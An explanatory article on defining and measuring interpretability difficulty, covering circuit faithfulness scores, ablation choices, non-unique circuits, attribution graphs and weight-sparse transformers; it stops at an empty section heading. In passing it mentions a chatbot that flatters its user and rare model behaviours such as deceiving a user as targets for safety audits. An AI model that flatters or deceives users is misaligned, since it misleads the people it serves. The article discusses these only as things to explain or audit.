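# Measuring how hard a neural network is to interpret, and comparing the result across models

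## What does it mean to say that one model is harder to interpret than another?

A neural network turns an input, such as a chess position or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its developers choose the layout of that arithmetic and the training data, but an automatic training process sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nothing records what each number is for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Its mechanistic branch examines the computation inside the network, whereas ordinary testing checks only the outputs. Researchers have examined networks that play chess, recognise images, predict the structure of proteins and write text. People sometimes say that a game-playing network is easier to understand than a language model, or that a large model is harder to understand than a small one.

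The claim that a chess network is easier to audit than a chatbot is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies which behaviours need explaining, how much of each behaviour the explanation has to get right, which methods are available, and who the analyst is. If the auditor wants to know how the chess network registers a fork (one piece attacking two others at once) and how the chatbot comes to flatter its user, the chess network is probably easier, if only because a few lines of code can determine whether a position contains a fork, and no such code exists for flattery. The chatbot looks easier if the questions are how it continues a phrase that has already appeared in the text and how the chess network picks its move in an arbitrary middlegame. Researchers worked out the repetition mechanism in small language models years ago, while the play of modern engines "remains opaque even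 to experts", according to *Chessformer* (2026). The analyst matters because a person who does not play chess, for example, will not recognise a pin in a diagram.

### What analysts look for inside a network

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. It splits the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. A model can be hard to interpret at any of these steps.

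Interpreting a network starts with its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for a given input. A neuron is a unit that contributes one number to such a list. A neuron is easiest to interpret when it has one meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere. Turning it up or down pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things.

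Analysts look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that they take to represent one property of the input. A direction is a weighted mix of neurons. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of a curve detector in a vision model. The strength of a feature φ in the activations h is their dot product, φᵀh, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

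The usual explanation for neurons with mixed meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles but can fit three directions 120 degrees apart. If each direction represents a feature, a feature of strength 1 along one direction shows up as −0.5 on each of the others. This error does little harm if the three features rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

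A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations h as Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z says how much of each to use. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the rewriting, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. Several thousand numbers might be rewritten as "entry 212 at 3.1, entry 9,040 at 0.8, all others zero". Someone still has to find out that entry 212 responds to, say, legal text.

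Features describe what a network represents. To describe what it does with them, analysts look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour. The standard small example comes from the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots and some chess networks. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Given the sequence A B C A B, it should predict C. One head, the previous-token head, writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C now contains information about B. A later head, the induction head, uses this information to attend from the final B to the position of C, and raises the probability of C as the next token. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit.

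An analyst can test such an explanation by ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, and then checking how the model's behaviour changes. If the model stops completing repeated sequences when the previous-token head is ablated, the behaviour depended on that head. The converse test keeps the circuit intact and ablates the rest of the model. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full model's behaviour.

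Analysts can also build a replacement model, a copy in which sparse, more readable approximations replace some layers. For a sentence with an open quotation mark, the copy might yield a graph in which a feature for "inside a quotation" feeds into another that makes a closing mark more likely. But this graph describes the copy, and two networks can compute the same output in different ways. Barez and colleagues warn that a replacement may therefore contain features and circuits that the original lacks.

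### Difficulty as a function

With these pieces in place, interpretability difficulty can have a definition. Write it as

D(M; B, α, T, A),

the least that analyst A, using tools T, must spend to reach an explanation of behaviours B in model M that scores at least α on a test fixed in advance. To call one model harder than another is to say that its D is larger, with the four arguments after the semicolon held equal or at least matched. For a chess network and a chatbot B can hardly be identical, so whoever compares them owes a reason for treating one set of behaviours as the counterpart of the other. Even the form of the output matters here. Most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. A chess network's move can be one output, while a chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each depending on those before it.

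The required accuracy α affects which of two models is easier to interpret, as well as how hard each one is. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. In one model, ten parts might account for 80% of a behaviour, with the rest spread over thousands of others. In a second model, forty parts might account for 99%. The first model is easier to interpret if α is 80%, but the second is easier if α is 95%, because explaining the first would then require many more parts.

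The available tools and analysts affect the result just as directly. *Chessformer* mentions readable features for forks and pins. To check features of this sort, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) used rule-based statistical tests, which are possible because chess has exact rules, and three human chess players, who scored features for consistency and complexity. Without the rules or the players, the same network would look harder to interpret.

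### Complexity, reach and work

D still leaves open what one counts as spending, and in practice people mean three different things by "hard".

Some mean the complexity of the mechanism. They ask for the size of the smallest explanation E that is accurate enough,

C(M; B, α) = min { size of E : accuracy of E on B ≥ α },

and do not care who finds it or how. Tools and analyst drop out of the formula, except that someone has to choose the language in which E is written. Others mean the reach of present tools. They fix a budget and ask what accuracy the available methods attain within it, so a model is hard if the methods stall early. And some mean work: the hours and computing power that people actually have to put in to get an acceptable explanation.

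Which of two models is harder to interpret can depend on which of these meanings one has in mind. One example is a small transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Sharkey and colleagues recount that such a network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Roughly, the network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotating, so the sums wrap around automatically. This account fits in a paragraph. A decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, might have 20,000 branches. A computer can print it in a second, and anyone can follow the printout to the correct output for any input, so it meets the definition of understanding as prediction. The tree is far harder to interpret by complexity, but the transformer is harder by the work of finding a correct account. Reach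 depends on the date, because the tools got little out of the transformer before someone thought of Fourier transforms, while the tree was readable all along.

Like networks that learn modular addition, small networks that learn group operations (rules for combining things, such as performing one rotation after another) seem to have compact mathematical descriptions. According to Barez and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed one in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both fell short and gave a framework that covers the two. So a mechanism with a short description can still take specialists years to work out. This history also complicates measuring difficulty by hours of work, because the hours spent on the 2023 account produced an explanation that later turned out to be partial.

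### Numbers that stand in for difficulty

None of the three can be read off a network with a ruler. An analyst has to pick some number that is measurable and hope that it tracks the quantity of interest. There are four main candidates:

- The share of behaviour that circuits explain is the fraction of a model's performance that the circuits found so far reproduce, and it tracks the reach of tools.
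- Description length is the number of bits needed to state an explanation together with whatever it leaves unexplained, and it tracks complexity.
- An automated explanation score records how well a language model, given a written description of a feature, predicts where that feature is active; it tracks reach too, but only for the step of describing parts.
- Analyst hours are the human working time needed to reach an explanation that passes a test fixed in advance, and they track work.

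The difference between an interpretability score and what it stands for is easiest to see in simpler models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) counts non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in decision trees as proxies for the mental effort needed to understand them. This is sensible within one model class, since a tree with 500 nodes is surely harder to take in than a tree with 20. But a tree with 20 nodes and a linear model with 20 coefficients may not take the same effort to understand, and Billa et al. choose not to compare interpretability across model classes. Such a comparison is meaningful only if equal scores stand for equal amounts of the thing measured, a condition called measurement invariance.

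Even a good measure of interpretability can mislead if there is a confound, meaning some other difference between the models that also affects the score. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of "simulatability" in which 1,000 people ran small models by hand and the researchers counted the operations involved. They used synthetic data so that participants could not draw on knowledge of the subject, and trained every type of model on every dataset so that no type would look simple merely because it had an easy problem. Participants saw each model through a particular diagram or worksheet, so the results reflect both the model and its presentation, a confound the researchers could only acknowledge.

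Human-like concepts in a language model might simply reflect the human writing it was trained on. AlphaZero learned chess without human data, so it can serve as a control. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues used simple probes in 2022 to read concepts out of AlphaZero's layers. The "bishop pair", for example, was clearest in the middle to late layers, very late in training. Human data can't explain that concept's presence, but the result still depends on the analysts' own knowledge of chess, since they had to know the concept to look for it.

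### Claims about specialists and claims about scale

People want these comparisons to inform decisions. If specialist systems are easier to check, that is a reason to prefer them where mistakes would do serious harm. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay in favour of AI that remains a human tool, lists the Go program AlphaGo among systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes the behaviour of a well-tuned narrow system as "statistically characterizable, auditable, and certifiable", provided the inputs resemble its training data. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for language models that specialise in one domain, on the grounds that reviewers can trace their explicit reasoning steps and check their code, while general models are hard to audit in this way.

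These claims differ more than they seem to, and none of them is about mechanisms inside the network. Controlling a model is different from understanding it. Statistical guarantees come from testing outputs, so they can hold for a system whose workings nobody has examined. Legible reasoning is a property of the text that a model writes, and *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* itself notes that a general model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its answer. Showing that a specialist model's written reasoning does reflect that computation would require a separate argument.

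The belief that larger models are harder to understand matters because, if it is right, the most capable models are also the ones that people can check least. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three grounds for this belief in models of 70 billion parameters and more. First, the possible paths between components multiply until nobody can study heads one at a time, so interpreting the model takes more work. Second, superposition may worsen, which would limit what SAEs can recover. Third, each output may depend on more heads, each contributing less, which would make the mechanism itself more complex. Only the growth in components is certain; the paper presents the other two grounds as possibilities. According to Barez and colleagues, training the sparse layers for a replacement model can already take thousands of GPU-hours (hours on one specialised chip) for a language model of 9 billion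 parameters.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a trend in the opposite direction. It covers two families of language models, with and without an added module that ties the computation to human-understandable concepts, over a thousandfold range of training compute. All four of its interpretability metrics improved as compute grew. This is compatible with the worry that scale makes models harder to interpret, because the metrics apply to models designed to be readable and the worry concerns models that were not. A reader who sees only the claims "interpretability improves with scale" and "interpretability gets harder with scale" cannot tell that they concern different kinds of model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also finds no consensus on how to score the quality of an interpretation. The first proposal it lists is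 causal faithfulness, which researchers test when they ask how much of a behaviour a circuit explains.

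## What share of a model's behaviour do its known circuits explain?

Language models usually continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and its circuit is the most studied in any language model. A model gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, before converting these scores into probabilities. Researchers measure performance on the task by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is large if the model strongly favours the right name and negative if it favours the wrong one.

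Suppose an analyst has found a circuit C for this task. To test it, they ablate everything outside C and measure the logit difference again. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, define the circuit's faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the measure of performance (here the logit difference), M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every part ablated. The subtraction matters because a fully ablated model may still prefer one name to the other, and the circuit should get no credit for that. A circuit with f = 0 does no better than the empty one, and a circuit with f = 1 matches the full model. The result looks like a percentage, but f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, and it can also fall below 0.

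Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of a model's performance with 1–2% of the connections between its parts. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 32,491 of these connections, so a circuit of that size would have roughly 325 to 650.

Faithfulness can't be the only requirement, because the full model is perfectly faithful to itself. A circuit should also be minimal, meaning it contains nothing that an analyst could remove without loss, and complete, meaning it contains everything in the model that contributes to the behaviour. A faithful circuit can be incomplete if the model has two routes to the same answer, because either route may reproduce the behaviour alone.

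Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideals into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two were in networks that researchers had hard-coded to do a task, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained transformers:

- None was equivalent to its full model, in the sense that circuit and model outperform each other about equally often.
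- Only the induction circuit passed the test for completeness. In this test the analyst ablates the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is still related to the full model's performance.
- The induction circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test for minimality. The IOI circuit failed, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections without much effect. They could remove about 50% from a circuit that picks an end year later than a given start year.

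So the IOI circuit contains connections that do nothing for the task, and also lacks some that do something.

### How the ablation changes the score

Take an invented model with a logit difference of 3.0. With one kind of ablation, the circuit scores 2.6 and the empty circuit 0.2, so

f = (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.86.

With another kind of ablation, the same circuit scores 2.3 and the empty circuit 1.4:

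f = (2.3 − 1.4) / (3.0 − 1.4) = 0.56.

The circuit's own score fell by only 0.3. Most of the drop in f comes from the empty circuit's much higher score under the second ablation, which leaves less for the circuit to explain. The plain ratio m(C)/m(M) would be 0.87 under the first ablation and 0.77 under the second.

The scores of real circuits are at least this sensitive to the choice of test. Wang and colleagues (2023) found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand and reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, using the plain ratio. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways.

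| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole parts | Much higher |
| Fill in activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of selected ones | Lower |
| Compute the averages over more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts, instead of taking one percentage of the averages | Much higher |

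Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions in the sentence, but when Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%.

The last row of the table follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. The averages are 2.25 for the model and 2.0 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. Calculated separately for each prompt, it recovers 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The percentage can become very large on prompts where the full model's logit difference between the two names is near zero, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even when the average is close to 100%, the circuit and the model may behave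 differently on many prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit has no true score for a better ablation to reveal, because the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to do. Their example is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each token. If an analyst replaces the activation on this connection with zero, the program fails, so the connection belongs to the circuit. If the analyst uses the activation from another input instead, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection doesn't belong. Whether the connection should count as part of the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

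The same choice arises with IOI. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while replacing activations with their average over similar sentences leaves that decision out of the test. Analysts can state which of these they want to explain, but a score from one kind of ablation is of little use for predicting the score from the other. Miller and colleagues list seven well-known papers, no two of which used the same procedure.

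### Whole components or single connections

The choice between ablating parts and ablating connections seems to matter more in larger models. Methods for finding circuits often select connections, such as the one from head 3 to head 9. Many researchers then test the circuit more loosely, leaving head 3 intact along with all its outgoing connections, including those the method rejected.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the difference in five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When a sequence was repeated, the models had to copy the token that had followed it before. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control condition with a natural mixture, and extracted three circuits per condition and model, 75 in all. They then tested the connections shared by the circuits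 for all five conditions in both ways. This shared core's accuracy was higher under the looser test, by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where it was only 0.12 with the other connections ablated.

These figures apply only to the shared core. Whole circuits did well under the strict test too, and in the four larger models every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Still, someone who used the loose test to compare a small model with a large one might conclude that a few connections explain the large model almost perfectly, when other connections produce most of the measured performance.

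The share explained also depends on the method used to find the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. They also tried EAP-IG, introduced by Hanna and colleagues, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients (the rates at which the output changes as activations change). In the larger models, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. Analysts using different methods could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well circuits explain copying in these models. Yet according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on the MIB benchmark.

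### Scoring many circuit sizes at once

An analyst can usually raise f by allowing a larger circuit. To avoid arguments over the right cut-off, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and combine the results. If Cₖ is the circuit that a method finds when it may use a proportion k of the connections, their two metrics are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

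The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and methods score well by finding parts that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. A good CMD score requires a circuit that reproduces what the model does, including its tendency to suppress the right answer.

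CPR and CMD can rank methods differently when circuits outperform the model. Suppose that one method's circuits have a faithfulness of about 1.2 at nearly every size, because they leave out heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name, while a second method's circuits stay at about 0.9. The first method scores better on CPR (1.2 against 0.9), and the second scores better on CMD (0.1 against 0.2), where lower is better. An analyst who wants to know which parts produce a skill might prefer the first method. CMD is the better guide to how much of the model's behaviour a circuit explains, because a circuit that does the task better than the model has failed to reproduce the model's behaviour.

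Both metrics compare methods on a given model and are awkward to use for comparing models. Mueller and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance the best and worst attainable values for a realistic network, so a CMD of 0.1 might be close to the optimum in one model and far from it in another. The proportion k is also measured on a linear scale, so circuits with less than 10% of the connections, which are the ones a person might hope to understand, make up only a tenth of the range.

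### Random circuits of the same size

A faithfulness of 0.86 is impressive only if an arbitrary part of the model would score lower. The score of an arbitrary part is a null baseline, the value a measure gives when there is nothing to find. Shi and colleagues construct this baseline by drawing random paths from the model's input to its output until they have a circuit of the desired size. They repeat this 100 times and check whether the candidate circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of the random ones.

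A circuit that is no more faithful than random circuits of the same size has little claim to explain the model's behaviour. Comparing it with larger random circuits is a harder test. The IOI circuit and the one for comparing years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For the induction and documentation circuits, the figure was 30%. Even a random circuit that large can fail because it lacks one of the few connections the task needs.

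How much a pass means depends on how researchers draw the random circuits. All 75 Pythia circuits beat 100 random sets with the same number of connections. But Bayat Makou and colleagues picked these connections from across the whole model without requiring them to join up, so many sets probably had no useful route from input to output. Random paths from input to output are harder to beat.

Shi and colleagues also tested the converse, whether removing the candidate circuit did more damage than removing a random one. When they replaced the removed parts' activations with ones from altered prompts, removing the IOI circuit changed the model's behaviour more than removing the entire model did. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead (zero ablation). They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

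### When many circuits fit

A network can contain many circuits that each reproduce its behaviour, although the phrase "the IOI circuit" suggests there is only one to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks so small that they could list every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error. The researchers found an average of 536 ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates. The median number of these readings per network rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

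They also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate the circuits in the whole network, so they searched only its last few layers, a sub-network with three inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because that circuit can be combined with each of those in the last layers; otherwise it has none.

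Each of these 3,209 circuits has a perfect score, so the "share of behaviour" a circuit explains can't be a separate portion of the network's behaviour, since those portions would have to add up to 100%. The score shows only that the circuit is sufficient to reproduce the behaviour under the test. It doesn't show whether the network works the same way as the circuit.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Any of the 3,209 circuits can be used to predict outputs on the tested inputs. The choice of circuit matters more for predicting what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, where circuits that agree on every tested input may differ. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing by size didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation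 in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

Toy networks may exaggerate the problem of non-uniqueness. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each. Language models have far more to do than that, but the Pythia results suggest that they still have the problem in a milder form. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from the same frequency band, compared with 68–73% in the smallest. These circuits still performed equally well on one another's test data. Heads that do the two steps of the induction mechanism were concentrated in the part common to all three circuits, which suggests that the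 circuits are variants of one computation rather than rival accounts of it.

One response is to count only the connections that recur across circuits, but how much these explain depends on how often they must recur. In the largest Pythia model, connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions recover 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, compared with 71% in the smallest model. Connections that appear in at least three of the five recover nearly all of it in the largest model. This suggests that larger models have more interchangeable routes for the same computation, and that the search picks different ones each time. The drop from 71% to 14% is therefore not clear evidence that larger models are harder to explain.

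Hanna and colleagues found that a new circuit can share most of its parts with a known circuit and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, so overlap is a poor substitute for measuring faithfulness. The Pythia circuits show that low overlap does not prove that a circuit has failed.

### A share of what?

All of these scores divide by the model's performance on one chosen task. The IOI score is even narrower because the logit difference compares only "Mary" and "John", so a circuit could reproduce it perfectly while ranking "the" above both names. The altered prompts narrow the task further. Mueller and colleagues point out that using a random name in the altered prompt changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random one.

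To get from tasks to a model's behaviour as a whole, one would need something like

coverage = Σ w_b · f(C_b),

where the sum runs over all behaviours b, w_b is the weight of each behaviour, and f counts as zero wherever nobody has found a circuit. (Values of f above 1 would need some correction, or an overperforming circuit could make up for a missing one.) Suppose that the behaviours with known circuits make up 2% of a model's predictions and that the average faithfulness is 0.86. Coverage is then 1.7%.

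Nobody has a list of all behaviours, and there are several defensible ways to weight them. Weighting by frequency in ordinary text would favour grammar and common phrases. A safety auditor might give most of the weight to rare behaviours such as deceiving a user. The tasks studied so far fit neither scheme, because researchers choose tasks that are simple enough to study. Hanna and colleagues picked six tasks that GPT-2 small could manage. On one of them, naming the category that a thing belongs to, they dropped the inputs on which the model did badly. This selection is reasonable for testing a method, because a circuit for a skill that the model lacks would mean little. But it probably makes the average faithfulness of published circuits higher than the average for a random sample of behaviours.

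### Attribution graphs and their coverage

A method that works on arbitrary prompts comes closer to a fair denominator for this share. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers build a replacement model in which sparse features stand in for the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between a transformer's attention layers. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

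A simple measure of coverage is how often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model, with 10 million features, matched on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This excluded trivial predictions, which would probably have raised the figure. It also excluded the original's mistakes, which may be what an auditor most wants to understand.

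For the graphs, the researchers go a step further. They add error nodes, correction terms that make up whatever the features get wrong on the prompt in question, and they hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output now matches the original exactly. This match is no evidence of understanding, since the error nodes guarantee it, so the researchers need to know how much of the work the error nodes do. They use two scores:

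- The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts from the input tokens and travels through features. The rest starts from error nodes.
- The completeness score looks at the inputs of each node separately. It is the share of these inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes, averaged with more weight for nodes that influence the output more.

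Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node, and the feature gets 60% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The completeness score averages shares like the 70% and 60% instead of multiplying them, so error nodes lower it less, especially when a computation has many steps. This score differs from a circuit's completeness, which requires that nothing relevant lies outside the circuit.

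A graph with a high value on either score still omits part of the model's computation, because it takes the attention patterns as given. It shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost none from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" affects the output by directing attention. Such a graph would also miss the main step of the induction circuit, which is attending to the right place.

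People also have to be able to read the graph, but a full one can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. They then check the mechanism by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. The effects generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

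When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This may be the least misleading coverage figure available, because it counts failures. It is also the least rigorous, because the researchers judged for themselves what was satisfying, said the figure was hard to quantify precisely, and chose prompts that are not a random sample of what people ask a chatbot. The figure can't be compared with the 87% for the IOI circuit, which is a share of a logit difference rather than of prompts.

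### Comparing the share between two models

If circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 in one model and 0.6 in another, the difference is informative about the models only if both can do the task. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI prompts in the MIB benchmark right, but only 6% of the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions. When the full model hardly outperforms the empty circuit, the denominator of f is close to zero and the score is meaningless.

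The prompts, the altered prompts, the performance measure and the kind of ablation then need to be the same for both models. Reporting m(∅) for each model would also help, because the same ablation can leave more of the behaviour intact in one model than in the other, as with the 0.2 and the 1.4 in the invented example. The analyst should test either connections or whole parts in both models, and use the same search method with comparable effort. The analyst should also extract several circuits per task and report the scores of random circuits alongside theirs.

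Circuit size is harder to match. Pythia-410m has 80,581 connections between its parts, and Pythia-1b, despite having more parameters, has only 10,009, because its developers gave it fewer layers and heads. A budget of 1% allows about 800 connections in the first model and 100 in the second. A budget of 100 connections for each would be equal in another sense, but it would be a far smaller proportion of the first model. Neither is obviously right. (Fixing the performance and comparing the sizes runs into the same problem.)

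Replacement models raise a similar question about effort. Ameisen and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model using 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million. Nobody knows how many features each model would need for a fair comparison, so these figures don't establish that the more capable model is harder to explain.

An analyst can test two language models on the same sentences. To compare a chess network with a language model, the analyst also has to decide which change to a board corresponds to swapping a name in a sentence. They might remove the knight that delivers a fork, move it one square, or replace the whole position. Each choice gives a different m(∅) and can put different parts of the network into the circuit, so the choice could produce the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 even if the two models were equally easy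 to explain.

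## How long is the shortest faithful description of a mechanism?

Faithfulness scores an explanation of a given size. An analyst can also fix the faithfulness and look for the smallest explanation that reaches it. The size of that explanation is the complexity C(M; B, α) from the definition of difficulty. Size matters because nobody can keep a mechanism of ten thousand parts in mind. The simplest measure of size is the number of connections in a circuit.

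### Counting connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) used this count to compare ordinary language models with models trained at OpenAI to have simple circuits. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of a network affects another. Ordinary models are called dense because almost every weight is nonzero. To train the sparse models, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

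The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string and continue with `.add` or `+=` accordingly.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They gave every node (a neuron, or a channel through which a layer reads or writes) a switch that either left it alone or froze it at its average activation over the training data. An automatic process adjusted the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. They measured a circuit's size by counting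 its edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes across tasks, which limits the effect of a single very large circuit. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss (average error in predicting code), and this ratio held across target losses. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes badly damaged the model's performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

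Part of the ratio may come from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes but keeps every edge between the remaining ones. If ten channels feed into ten neurons in a dense model, nearly all of the 100 possible edges exist and count towards the size, even if only a dozen matter. In a sparse model, most of the 100 are already zero. Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Doing so would probably narrow the gap, though it is unknown by how much.

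They also plotted pretraining loss against average circuit size for models of different widths and sparsities. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. By this measure and within this family, a larger model can therefore be easier to interpret. But they found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and longer training generally made circuits larger, though it also improved predictions. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of comparable ability.

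The best evidence that the count tracks something useful comes from circuits that the researchers read in full. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the string has to close. In the circuit for nested lists, the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to misjudge long nested lists. Both the model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake.

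These findings concern models built to have small circuits, but most people want to know about models that already exist. As a first step, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. A circuit size obtained this way describes the sparse model rather than the dense one, a weakness shared by any figure from a replacement model.

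### What a single connection does

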